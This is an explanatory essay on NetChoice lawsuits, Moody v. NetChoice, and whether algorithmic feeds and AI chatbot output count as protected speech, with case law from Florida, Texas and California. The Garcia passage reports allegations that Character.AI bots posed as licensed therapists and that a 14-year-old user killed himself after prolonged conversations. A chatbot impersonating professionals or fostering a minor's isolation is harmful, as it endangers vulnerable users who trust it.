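# NetChoice, the First Amendment and the regulation of algorithms and AI

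## NetChoice's lawsuits and how a court tests a law under the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government from abridging the freedom of speech. It restricts only governments, so a website does not violate it by deleting a post, but a state may well violate it by ordering the website to restore the post. Since 2021, much of the law on how this rule applies to online services has come from lawsuits by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. The best known of these lawsuits, *Moody v. NetChoice*, reached the Supreme Court in 2024. Courts and scholars now use the case to examine whether the First Amendment protects algorithmic feeds and the output of AI models, and therefore how far a state can regulate either.

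NetChoice is a trade group founded in 2001 and based in Washington, D.C. Its members in January 2026 included social media companies such as Meta, Snap and X, as well as Amazon, Netflix, OpenAI, Airbnb, PayPal and Waymo. It usually sues before a state law takes effect, often together with another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). It sues the officials who would enforce the law and asks a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the law while the case is pending. In Florida in 2021, according to NetChoice's timeline, the two groups sued on 27 May and asked for an injunction on 3 June. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida (2021) granted it on 30 June, one day before the law was due to take effect.

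None of NetChoice's suits appears to challenge a law written for AI developers or AI models, even though OpenAI is a member. NetChoice seems to influence AI law indirectly, through companies that cite its cases in their own suits, judges who follow those cases, and scholars who base arguments on them.

A judge who grants a preliminary injunction predicts that the challenger will probably win, but does not yet rule that the law is unconstitutional. The judge also finds that waiting would cause harm that money cannot later repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor blocking the law for now. In speech cases the prediction matters most, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable harm. Judge Robert Pitman relied on that rule when he blocked a Texas law in 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary,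 *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. Because these injunctions rest on predictions, the word "likely" appears in nearly every ruling in the field, and an appeals court can undo a NetChoice victory before a trial.

### The questions a court asks

A court first checks whether the challenger has standing, meaning a real stake in the dispute. A trade association can sue on its members' behalf if the members could have sued themselves, the case fits the association's purpose, and the court does not need individual members to take part. Texas objected in 2021 that platforms were getting "their lobbying groups" to sue for them, but Pitman rejected the objection. The challenger must also choose how much of the law to attack. An as-applied challenge seeks to stop the state from enforcing a law against a particular party or activity, while a facial challenge seeks to strike down the whole law.

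The court then asks whether the law regulates speech. Speech includes editorial judgment, which means choosing, excluding and arranging material in a compilation, even when other people wrote all of it, as an editor does with a letters page. A fire code that also covers a newspaper's offices does not regulate speech, so a court will uphold it on very little justification.

If the law does regulate speech, the court picks a level of scrutiny. The choice depends mainly on whether the law is content-based, meaning it singles out speech for its subject or message, or content-neutral, meaning it burdens speech for some other reason. Speech tied to a commercial transaction gets milder tests, named after the Supreme Court decisions *Central Hudson* (1980) and *Zauderer* (1985). Laws that require someone to speak (compelled speech) usually count as content-based, but the *Zauderer* test is an exception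 for certain business disclosures.

| Test | Where it applies | What the law needs in order to stand |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Laws that do not regulate speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose |
| *Zauderer* review | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to the state's interest, and no undue burden on speech |
| *Central Hudson* test | Commercial speech, such as truthful advertising | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without restricting much more speech than it needs to |
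| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws that burden speech | An important interest, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most content-based laws | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring to it; laws rarely pass |

Last, the court applies the test to the law and to the state's evidence. For example, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, recently overturned an injunction against Florida's ban on social media accounts for children under 14 (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law that targets*). The judges thought the law was probably content-neutral and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, because protecting minors from social media addiction is an important interest and the law does not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires.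 The same court lifted an injunction that NetChoice had won against Georgia's age-check law (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*).

### Two state laws and two appeals courts

*Moody* began with two 2021 laws, Florida's SB 7072 and Texas's HB 20. Legislators in both states believed large platforms were suppressing conservative speech.

The Florida law forbade platforms to ban candidates for office or to use ranking algorithms on posts by or about candidates, and it gave special protection to "journalistic enterprises". It required platforms to apply their standards consistently and let users opt out of algorithmic ranking, and it limited rule changes to one every 30 days. It also imposed disclosure duties, such as publishing moderation standards and explaining individual moderation decisions to the users affected.

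Texas's law, HB 20, was broader and simpler. It barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly active users in the United States from "censoring" users or posts based on viewpoint. It too required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions, as well as to run a complaint system and publish a transparency report twice a year.

District judges blocked both laws, and then the appeals courts split. The Eleventh Circuit held in May 2022 that content moderation is editorial judgment and that most of the Florida law was probably unconstitutional. Judge Robert Hinkle, who has had the Florida case from the start, later listed the result for each provision in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). Of the twelve entries, the Eleventh Circuit had let three stand: the duties to publish standards, to give notice of rule changes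 and to disclose view counts. It had kept the rest blocked, including the duty to explain each moderation decision.

Four months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached the opposite conclusion on nearly every point. It held that removing posts for their viewpoint is not speech by the platform, and it likened platforms to conduits for other people's messages. It added that the explanation duty would probably survive *Zauderer* review anyway, because platforms already ran a complaint-and-appeal process and needed only to "scale up", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted when it summarized the ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*.

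The Texas law took effect briefly. The Fifth Circuit lifted Pitman's injunction on 11 May 2022, without giving reasons, and the Supreme Court restored it on 31 May by five votes to four. After ruling for Texas in September, the Fifth Circuit agreed to keep its decision on hold while NetChoice appealed.

### Why the Supreme Court vacated both judgments

On 1 July 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court decisions, with all nine Justices agreeing on that result. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion rested on the form of the suit. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, yet the parties and both appeals courts had argued almost entirely about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had worked out what else the laws covered. Kagan wondered whether they applied to direct messages, Gmail's filtering of incoming mail, customer reviews on Etsy, payments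 between friends on Venmo, and Uber. Her concern was reasonable. Goldman (2024), a critic of both statutes, wrote in *Speech Nirvanas* that their definitions "undoubtedly reach services that look nothing like" social media.

In most areas of law, a party challenging a law on its face has to show that it has no valid applications, or close to none. In First Amendment cases, the challenger only has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The standard is lower because an overbroad speech law can deter people from speaking. To apply it, a court must list everything the law applies to, decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and compare the two groups.

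Suppose a state bars online services with more than ten million users from blocking material because of its political viewpoint, and the law covers both a company's news feed and its direct-message service. In the feed, the company removes some posts and ranks the rest under its own standards, so requiring it to carry posts it would have removed interferes with its editorial judgment. Assume this application of the law fails scrutiny. The message service, much like a telephone company, delivers messages between people without selecting among them. Barring the company from blocking those messages for their politics may not affect any of its own expression, so assume this application is valid.

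Whether the court strikes down the whole law now depends on how its unconstitutional applications compare with its constitutional ones. If the law covers fifty large feeds and two message services, a court would probably strike it down. If it covers five feeds and a great many message, email and payment services, it survives the facial challenge, even though its rule for feeds is unconstitutional. The company can still bring an as-applied suit to protect its own feed, but that suit doesn't directly protect anyone else. If the law also requires an explanation for every blocked item, the court has to repeat the analysis for that duty, asking for each service whether the requirement unduly burdens expression.

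The comparison is less like arithmetic than the example makes it look, because the Court in *Moody* did not specify what to count. A judge could count services, users, posts or statutory provisions, and the choice could easily decide the case.

### How much of Moody binds other courts

A holding is a ruling that a court had to make to decide the case. A Supreme Court holding binds every other court in the country on questions of federal law, and an appeals court's holding binds the federal trial courts in its circuit. Dicta, the parts of an opinion that were not needed to decide the case, are not strictly binding, though trial judges seldom ignore the Supreme Court's dicta. A concurrence, in which a judge agrees with the outcome but writes separately, may persuade other courts but does not bind them.

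The facial-challenge method in *Moody* is plainly part of the holding, but the status of the rest is disputed. Kagan also explained why curating a main feed is protected expression, and SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* lists four Justices who joined her opinion in full, giving it a majority of five. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined only parts of it. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three Justices, called everything beyond NetChoice's failure to prove its facial case "nonbinding" dicta, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court sends major internet case back to the lower courts* reported. Alito may be right on a strict definition of dicta, but that has made little difference in Florida, where Hinkle treated the passages on curation as settling whether the First Amendment applies. He gave Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence less weight, noting that she was "speaking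 for herself", but adopted part of her point about algorithms because he found it persuasive.

### What the test costs a challenger

Four months after *Moody*, the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to Pitman in *NetChoice v. Paxton* (Oldham, 2024). It instructed him to find out which companies HB 20 covers, which of their services it covers, and how each company moderates content on each service. NetChoice had argued that it was enough to consider the law's central applications, but Judge Andrew Oldham answered that the Supreme Court had corrected this very mistake. He added that even two feeds on one site may need separate treatment. X's "For You" and "Following" feeds might run on different algorithms, and it could matter whether an algorithm responds only to users' behavior or also applies the company's own standards.

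Evidence of this kind comes from discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. NetChoice had fought to avoid it. In 2021 it told the Texas court that the case raised only legal questions, and the judge gave the state only 30 days for discovery. That strategy made sense when a trade association could win with the text of a statute and a few declarations from its members, but it now hurts the challenger, who has the burden of building the record. WUSF (2025) reported that in May 2025 Florida asked a court to make the groups hand over information about platforms' moderation decisions. Companies that closely guard their ranking systems have to decide whether a facial victory is worth showing those systems to the officials they are suing.

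A challenger can also lose an injunction against a law while it gathers the facts. A district judge blocked a Mississippi law on minors' use of online platforms on 1 July 2024, the day of the *Moody* decision. The Fifth Circuit (2025) vacated that injunction the following April because the judge had not done the detailed factual analysis that *Moody* requires.

### The Florida and Texas cases since the remand

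In November 2024, NetChoice and CCIA amended their Florida complaint to add a claim they labeled as-applied. It covered their members' websites whenever those sites "curate and disseminate collections of third-party speech". After discovery closed, both sides asked Hinkle for summary judgment, a ruling without trial available only when no important fact is in dispute. He denied both requests on 18 June 2026.

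Florida lost because its whole motion rested on the theory that the First Amendment does not apply to the platforms' compilations. NetChoice and CCIA lost because the record still did not show how the statutes' unconstitutional applications compare with their constitutional ones. Hinkle agreed that the provisions the Eleventh Circuit had rejected are unconstitutional "in a substantial number of applications", but the statutes also reach beyond social media in the ordinary sense.

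Hinkle described the new claim as "quasi-facial" because it sought relief for a whole class of websites rather than one party. Under Eleventh Circuit precedent, such a claim must still meet the facial standard wherever it reaches beyond the challenger's own circumstances. This is awkward for trade associations, which sue to protect many companies at once.

The groups also argued that two provisions were too vague to obey. One forbids platforms to place posts by or about candidates above or below other posts, or to make them more or less prominent. Hinkle thought compliance "literally impossible" for any site that stays open, but he sent this claim to trial as well. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) blamed the Supreme Court for the need for a trial, which is right about the speech claims but doubtful about vagueness. Hinkle cited Eleventh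 Circuit authority that a hopelessly vague speech law is facially invalid by definition, and he left the issue for trial mainly because the same witnesses would testify there anyway. He wrote that a single platform suing over vagueness alone might well have won without a trial.

Atkins (2026, *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*) reported that Hinkle would hear the case without a jury in September. Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* had earlier given the date as 8 September. No verdict appears to have been published by early December 2026. As of the June order, the parties were still observing the 2021 injunction as far as the Eleventh Circuit had approved it.

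The Texas case is further behind. NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed that August, added part of a newer Texas statute, HB 3133, to the challenge. CCIA (2025) said at the time that enforcement of HB 20 remained on hold, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing at the end of November 2025. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld HB 20's general disclosure duties and its twice-yearly transparency report against a facial challenge. The Supreme Court did not review that ruling, and both sides accept that it still binds Pitman, the trial judge.

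## Is an algorithmic feed protected speech?

A judge has to know which applications of a law restrict speech before weighing the unconstitutional applications against the valid ones. In *Moody*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they rank and remove posts in their main feeds under their own standards. It is much less clear whether a company engages in expression when its feed simply gives each user more of what that user already watches, and recent lawsuits over feeds have mostly been about that question.

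### From newspapers to news feeds

Kagan started from four cases in which a government ordered a private party to carry someone else's message. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), Florida required a newspaper that had criticized a candidate to print the candidate's reply. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1986), California told a utility to include a consumer group's material in the billing envelopes that carried the utility's newsletter. In *Turner* (1994), federal rules made cable operators set aside channels for local broadcasters. In *Hurley* (1995), Massachusetts required the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay and lesbian group.

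In all four cases, the Court found that the order interfered with the party's own expression, because choosing what goes into a newspaper, a channel line-up or a parade is a kind of speech. The government lost three of the cases but eventually won *Turner*, in 1997, because the rules preserved local broadcasting.

The Court ruled against the hosts in two other cases. A shopping mall had to let people hand out leaflets, and law schools had to let the military recruit on campus. The mall's owner did not claim to be expressing anything, and a law school does not speak when it hosts job interviews, so neither host had a message that the visitors could distort. Kagan concluded from both groups of cases that requiring a host to carry other people's speech raises a First Amendment issue only if the host is expressing something itself and the requirement would alter that expression.

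She then applied the rule to the feeds. Algorithms choose the tiny fraction of billions of posts that a user sees, mostly based on the user's interests and past activity. But the companies also write rules about what they disfavor, and they demote, label or remove posts under those rules. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech. The Texas law would have forbidden such removals when they were based on a post's viewpoint. Texas's lawyer told the Court that a platform could delete all posts about Al-Qaeda, but not only the posts that favored it. Complying with the law would have changed a feed's message, much as printing the candidate's reply would have changed the *Miami Herald*'s.

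The Fifth Circuit had objected that platforms carry nearly everything and that nobody mistakes a user's post for the company's opinion. Kagan answered that the parade organizers in *Hurley* had also admitted almost everyone, and that excluding a few messages can be an especially pointed statement. Nobody would have thought a cable operator endorsed every program it carried, either, yet the Court in *Turner* still treated the operator's choice of channels as speech.

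Kagan did not decide whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied, because Texas's reason for the law failed even the milder test, which requires an interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Texas wanted to correct the mix of views on the platforms, but she wrote that a state cannot "prohibit speech to improve or better balance the speech market". She said that "many possible interests relating to social media" could meet the test, and government may, for example, enforce competition law. A law that restricts feeds to protect children's health would therefore not fail for the reason Texas's did.

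### Footnote 5 and Barrett's three algorithms

In footnote 5, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent content standards, so the Court decided nothing about them. It is unclear which real feeds fit that description, because Kagan acknowledged that user behavior drives most of the selection on Facebook and YouTube and still found that their feeds reflect the companies' own judgments. EFF, a digital rights group, reads the opinion as protecting customized feeds when the customization follows the company's own content rules.

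Barrett joined Kagan's opinion and wrote separately about three kinds of algorithm. In the first, people at a company decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate or take a certain position on public health, and write an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects that decision even if no human looks at most of the deletions, because the algorithm only carries out a choice that people made.

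Barrett's second algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, such as posts similar to those the user engaged with before. She wrote that the First Amendment implications "might be different" for this kind of algorithm. In her third case, the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to determine what counts as hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice.

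Barrett did not answer the question, and there are decent arguments either way. The owners chose the goal, and an editor who tells a deputy to cut hateful letters is still editing. But the deputy, unlike the model, is a person with free speech rights, and the owners may be unable to predict or explain which posts the model will treat as hateful. Barrett also asked whether it matters if foreign executives control a platform's policies, since foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights. She thought these questions favored as-applied challenges, in which a court can study one function of one service.

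Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, expressed stronger doubts about automation. He wrote that newspaper editors in 1974 were people who assigned articles and marked up typescript with a blue pencil, while platforms rank posts on factors they "have not revealed and may not even know". He asked whether an AI system's decisions are as expressive as a human's when even its programmers cannot explain them.

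Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson joined Kagan's review of the precedents, giving it six votes. All but Jackson also joined her application of those precedents to Facebook and YouTube and her rejection of the interest Texas asserted, giving those parts five votes.

Kagan included the discussion of feeds, which Alito dismissed as dicta, because the Fifth Circuit had made a serious error about the First Amendment and would presumably repeat it if the Court said nothing. Lower courts have mostly treated the discussion as authoritative and argued over its limits.

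Those limits may have more support than the vote on Kagan's opinion suggests. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, law professor Eugene Volokh counted four Justices who had raised the issue of AI curation. He later suggested that Jackson, who wanted to decide no more than necessary, might be a fifth. But raising the issue doesn't commit a Justice to an answer, and Barrett agreed with the majority about the feeds before the Court.

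### California's law on "addictive feeds"

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, comes close to testing the second of Barrett's cases. If a covered service knows that a user is a minor, it needs a parent's consent to show that user a feed of other users' posts selected or ranked using information about the minor or the minor's device. From 1 January 2027, the service must also take steps to find out which users are minors. The law leaves the posts available, so a teenager can still search for a video or follow the person who made it.

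NetChoice challenged the law both on its face and as applied to its members. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit rejected both challenges to the feed rules in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson (2025). It held that NetChoice lacked standing to bring the as-applied challenge. Whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, so the companies had to take part in the case themselves, and NetChoice had described only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in detail. The facial challenge failed for lack of evidence about the other services the law might cover. Nelson wondered whether it reached ESPN, chess.com or Airbnb, and he conceded that current doctrine may make the required showing "unrealistic".

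He avoided deciding which personalized feeds are speech, but he described a spectrum. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive, while one that responds only to users' behavior "probably is not". That goes further than footnote 5, which expressed no view. The remark is dictum, so a later panel could decline to follow it.

NetChoice won on a smaller provision of SB 976, which barred services from showing minors how many likes or shares a post had received unless a parent agreed. Nelson held that this rule was content-based because it let a site show a post but not its like or share count. The rule probably failed strict scrutiny because California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging sites to offer voluntary filters. NetChoice also won its facial challenge without having to survey the internet, because the rule affected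 every covered site in the same way. The court upheld another default, which kept minors' accounts private, because it was content-neutral and survived intermediate scrutiny.

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own as-applied suits, as Barrett had advised, with evidence about their systems. On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila (2026) denied them preliminary injunctions, finding that they had not shown their personalized feeds to be expressive (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

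Davila considered two steps in the companies' systems separately. Each company first removes or demotes material that breaks its community standards, and its algorithms then rank what remains for each user. Meta's models estimate, among other things, the probability that the user will like a post, comment on it, or watch a video to the end, and the system combines these estimates into one score. Davila accepted that the first step is expressive, because a ban on hate speech reflects a judgment that hate speech is bad, but SB 976 does not restrict that step. He noted that a company that shows someone a series of cat videos has no view on whether cats are good, and he thought the ranking was only "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

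The companies replied that their employees set the objectives and design the models. An invented example shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose a company scores each video by adding the chance of a like, four times the chance of a comment, and twice the chance that the user watches to the end. For one teenager, those chances are 30, 2 and 80 percent for a cat video, which scores 0.30 + 0.08 + 1.60 = 1.98. They are 10, 30 and 40 percent for a political rant, which scores 0.10 + 1.20 + 0.80 = 2.10 and appears first. If the company stops multiplying the chance of a comment by four, the cat video scores 1.92 and the rant scores 1.20, so the cat video appears first. The company's choice of weights determines which video the teenager sees first, even though nobody there has formed an opinion about either one.

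Davila considered human choices such as maximizing engagement insufficient to make a feed protected speech. In his view, the decision to maximize engagement conveys no message, and the algorithm rather than the company determines what each user will find interesting.

Davila's ruling fits the text of SB 976 well, since the law restricts the use of personal data and does not regulate content standards. Its use of *Moody* is less convincing, because Davila wrote that the Court had "expressed skepticism" about personalized feeds when the majority had only left the issue open. He borrowed his comparison of feeds to "dumb pipes" from Alito's opinion, which three Justices signed. Kagan, by contrast, looked at the feed as a whole and called "the larger offering" the platform's own. The appeal may depend on whether the Ninth Circuit examines the whole feed or only the step that California regulates.

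Davila also refused to block the law during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September, the companies asked the appeals court to block the feed rules, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported. No decision on that request appears to have been published by early December.

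In August 2025 a North Carolina judge let the state's consumer-protection suit against TikTok proceed despite the company's First Amendment defense. The suit accuses TikTok of designing its app to hook children. At that early stage the judge had to assume that the state's factual allegations were true, so the ruling is little evidence of what TikTok's algorithm does.

The next dispute is over New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024, which restricts algorithmic feeds and nighttime notifications for users under 18. The final rules take effect on 25 January 2027, according to NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*. NetChoice sued in November 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*), and asked a federal judge to block the rules before they take effect. The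 New York court does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but it may face the same question of whether a trade association can prove how each member's algorithm works without the members joining the suit.

### How broadly scholars would protect feeds

Volokh argues for broad protection of curated feeds in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Private Power*. He reasons that government has little power to restrict misinformation, so readers depend on private publishers to screen it out, and that platforms also need to remove spam and abuse to keep a discussion usable. He concludes that platforms have the same power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages, however much the platforms influence public debate.

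In *Lochner.com?*, Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier argue that the Court was too categorical. They would allow modest duties on platforms, such as treating political candidates' speech equally. Volokh, who was responding to them, grants that narrow laws against a platform swaying an election might deserve some latitude, so the two sides are closer on this than their conclusions suggest.

These arguments are mainly about moderation and apply less easily to a feed that predicts clicks. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a stricter test, under which speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. A company whose machine-learning system assembles millions of feeds that no employee has seen would have trouble meeting it. The test identifies a real difference between such a feed and a newspaper, but it is hard to reconcile with *Turner*, since a cable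 operator has not watched most of what it carries, though it does know which channels it picked.

Davila adopted a narrower distinction proposed by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and a group of law and technology scholars, who argued that personalization systems "are designed to evaluate users, not messages". This distinction would leave moderation protected and not require a company to foresee every result. But a recommender has to evaluate both users and messages, because it cannot match a video to a viewer without some information about the video.

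In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, Calvert (2026) argued that Davila's ruling harms both platforms and minors, who lose an efficient way to find lawful material. The objection about minors does not depend on whether the feed is the platform's speech, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

### What a platform may lose by winning

If a platform persuades a court that its feed is speech, it may weaken its defense against lawsuits over what the feed recommended. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If the feed is the company's own speech, a plaintiff can argue that Section 230 does not cover it because no one else provided it.

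The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, accepted this argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after attempting a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's For You page had recommended a video of it to her. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, but the appeals court revived the claims about TikTok's recommendations. It reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression under *Moody*, the recommendation was TikTok's speech and Section 230 did not cover it. The court thought footnote 5 did not apply, because the algorithm used more than the girl's own activity, including her age and other demographic data.

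Davila later described the same For You feed as a mirror with no message of its own. TikTok has therefore lost in two courts because of opposite findings about whether its feed is speech.

The Third Circuit's inference is doubtful. *Moody* did not interpret Section 230, and a feed can be the platform's expression while each video in it remains information from a user, just as an anthology is an editor's selection of other people's poems. Congress also wrote Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. If editing forfeited the protection, Section 230 would not protect a service like Prodigy. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 barred claims that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the gunman who killed nine people at a Charleston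 church. The court reasoned that arranging and promoting posts is part of publishing them.

*Anderson*, however, reasonably distinguishes selecting a video for a user from merely storing it. Nylah's mother objected that TikTok had selected a dangerous video for a ten-year-old, which the video's maker had not done. Even if courts accept that distinction and a platform loses Section 230 protection, the plaintiff still has to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective and that this caused the harm. The company can also raise the First Amendment again as a defense.

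## Is the output of an AI model protected speech?

A feed ranks posts that people wrote, while a chatbot produces new sentences, most of which nobody at the company that built it will read. Judges have only begun to consider whether those sentences are speech, and the most discussed ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, left the question open.

### The Garcia case

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he talked with bots posing as licensed therapists and as *Game of Thrones* characters, spent more and more time alone, and quit his school basketball team, according to *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026). He killed himself in February 2024, by her account soon after a last exchange with one of the characters.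 Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, for negligence and wrongful death, among other claims, and sued Google over its alleged role in developing the technology.

Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that courts had consistently thrown out suits blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide, according to a summary of the motion by the think tank AEI. It also relied on listeners' rights, the public's First Amendment interest in receiving information regardless of who or what produced it. Under this argument, a court that forced the company to change what its chatbots write would violate users' rights, even if the company had no speech rights in the output.

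Garcia replied that output is speech only if a human intends to communicate a message through it. The National Constitution Center noted that she cited an Eleventh Circuit case about a talking cat named Blackie, in which the judges said that a cat is not a person with free speech rights. That precedent doesn't help her much, because the company was asserting its users' rights rather than the chatbot's. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief supporting her that argued, more modestly, that the judge could not settle the question without evidence.

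In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to proceed. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", the Free Speech Center reported, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the users' right did not yet help the company. In her view, the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

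Conway based her doubts partly on Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out a company's decision to exclude a message with a system in which a large language model makes the decision. The comparison with Conway's case is loose, since Barrett was discussing a model that deletes other people's posts and only asked a question about it. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech group FIRE called Conway's reliance on the concurrence misplaced.

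In *Garcia*, Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss, which tests only whether a case can continue. She did not hold that AI output is not speech, though critics and supporters have sometimes treated the ruling that way. Character Technologies could have raised the First Amendment again with evidence about how its models work. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the parties later settled. No appeals court appears to have reviewed Conway's reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

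### The developer as editor

In *AI + 1A*, Corbin Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that a chatbot's output is the developer's own protected expression. Barthold extends *Moody*'s reasoning about feeds to AI developers. A developer selects the text a model learns from, which influences the views the model can reproduce. It then trains the model to favor some kinds of answers and adds guardrails that make it refuse certain requests.

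Barthold's best evidence is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system. The episode shows that a developer can control the slant of its model's output and that the public notices it. That control is not enough to prove the output is expression, though, since a carmaker also controls how its brakes are made, and people blame it when they fail.

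The main case against this theory appeared on 7 June 2024, about three weeks before *Moody*. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, the law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argued that developers design a model like ChatGPT to be able to say almost everything rather than something in particular, so its answers are not communications from one human being to another. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly don't know, and it can name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI prefers another.

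Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, had argued similarly in 2022 that when no individual has meaningfully programmed the substance of an algorithm's output, that output should not count as the speech of the people who built the algorithm. Salib (2024) kept to his position after *Moody*, maintaining in the abstract of his longer article, published that November, that when a model produces text, "no one thereby communicates".

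Barthold answers with two examples, the parade in *Hurley* and Jackson Pollock's paintings. The parade's organizers let almost anyone march and had no single message, yet the Court protected it. Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, yet nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his work. Both examples work well against the claim that expression must convey a particular message to be protected, and the Court itself mentioned Pollock in *Hurley* when it rejected that requirement.

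The parade and Pollock examples work less well against the objection that no person is communicating. Each group in the parade consisted of people with something to say, and the organizers could see who was applying to march. Pollock looked at the finished canvas and decided to exhibit it. OpenAI's staff never see most of ChatGPT's answers, and no other person writes them. Barthold also compares a chatbot to a library, whose staff cannot know every view on the shelves, but people wrote the library's books.

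*Moody* helps Barthold on one point, because it implies that a company can express itself through a collection without knowing or endorsing everything in it. That weakens the argument based on the rootworm and Beatle examples. But people wrote the posts in Facebook's feeds, and Kagan did not consider a system that composes the material itself.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, written before *Moody*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) found the developer's claim plausible but difficult. They compared a developer to a publisher who sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. They also worried that the argument would protect too much, because a company influences its speech in many ways, such as hiring and firing people, and the First Amendment surely does not protect all of them. Barthold's view that some human choice "somewhere along the chain" is enough has the same problem.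 He adds that the end product must be expressive, which excludes most machinery but doesn't show whose expression a chatbot's answer is.

The editor theory seems to fit some output much better than the rest. If employees write a rule that a chatbot must not praise terrorism, its refusal to do so reflects a human decision, much like Facebook's ban on hate speech. The answer about the rootworm less clearly reflects anyone's editorial judgment. A court could protect the refusal but not the rootworm answer, just as Davila separated Meta's moderation from its ranking.

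Barthold would object that judges should not measure how much choice went into a work, since an editor may print an article on a hunch or after flipping a coin. His warning about unworkable tests is fair, but in both examples a person still decided to print the article. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) would let courts take evidence on the human contribution, including what share of the training data people wrote and whether users' prompts shape the results. Mwafulirwa concludes that today's chatbots still have an unbroken link to human speakers. However, the share of human-written data is a doubtful measure, because a program that picked random words from a human-written dictionary would score perfectly on it.

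### The rights of the people who read the output

Volokh and his co-authors thought listeners had the strongest claim, because it does not depend on anyone having spoken through the model. They relied on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the rights of the American addressee and did not ask whether the Chinese publisher had any. Readers likewise have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, even though dead authors have no constitutional rights.

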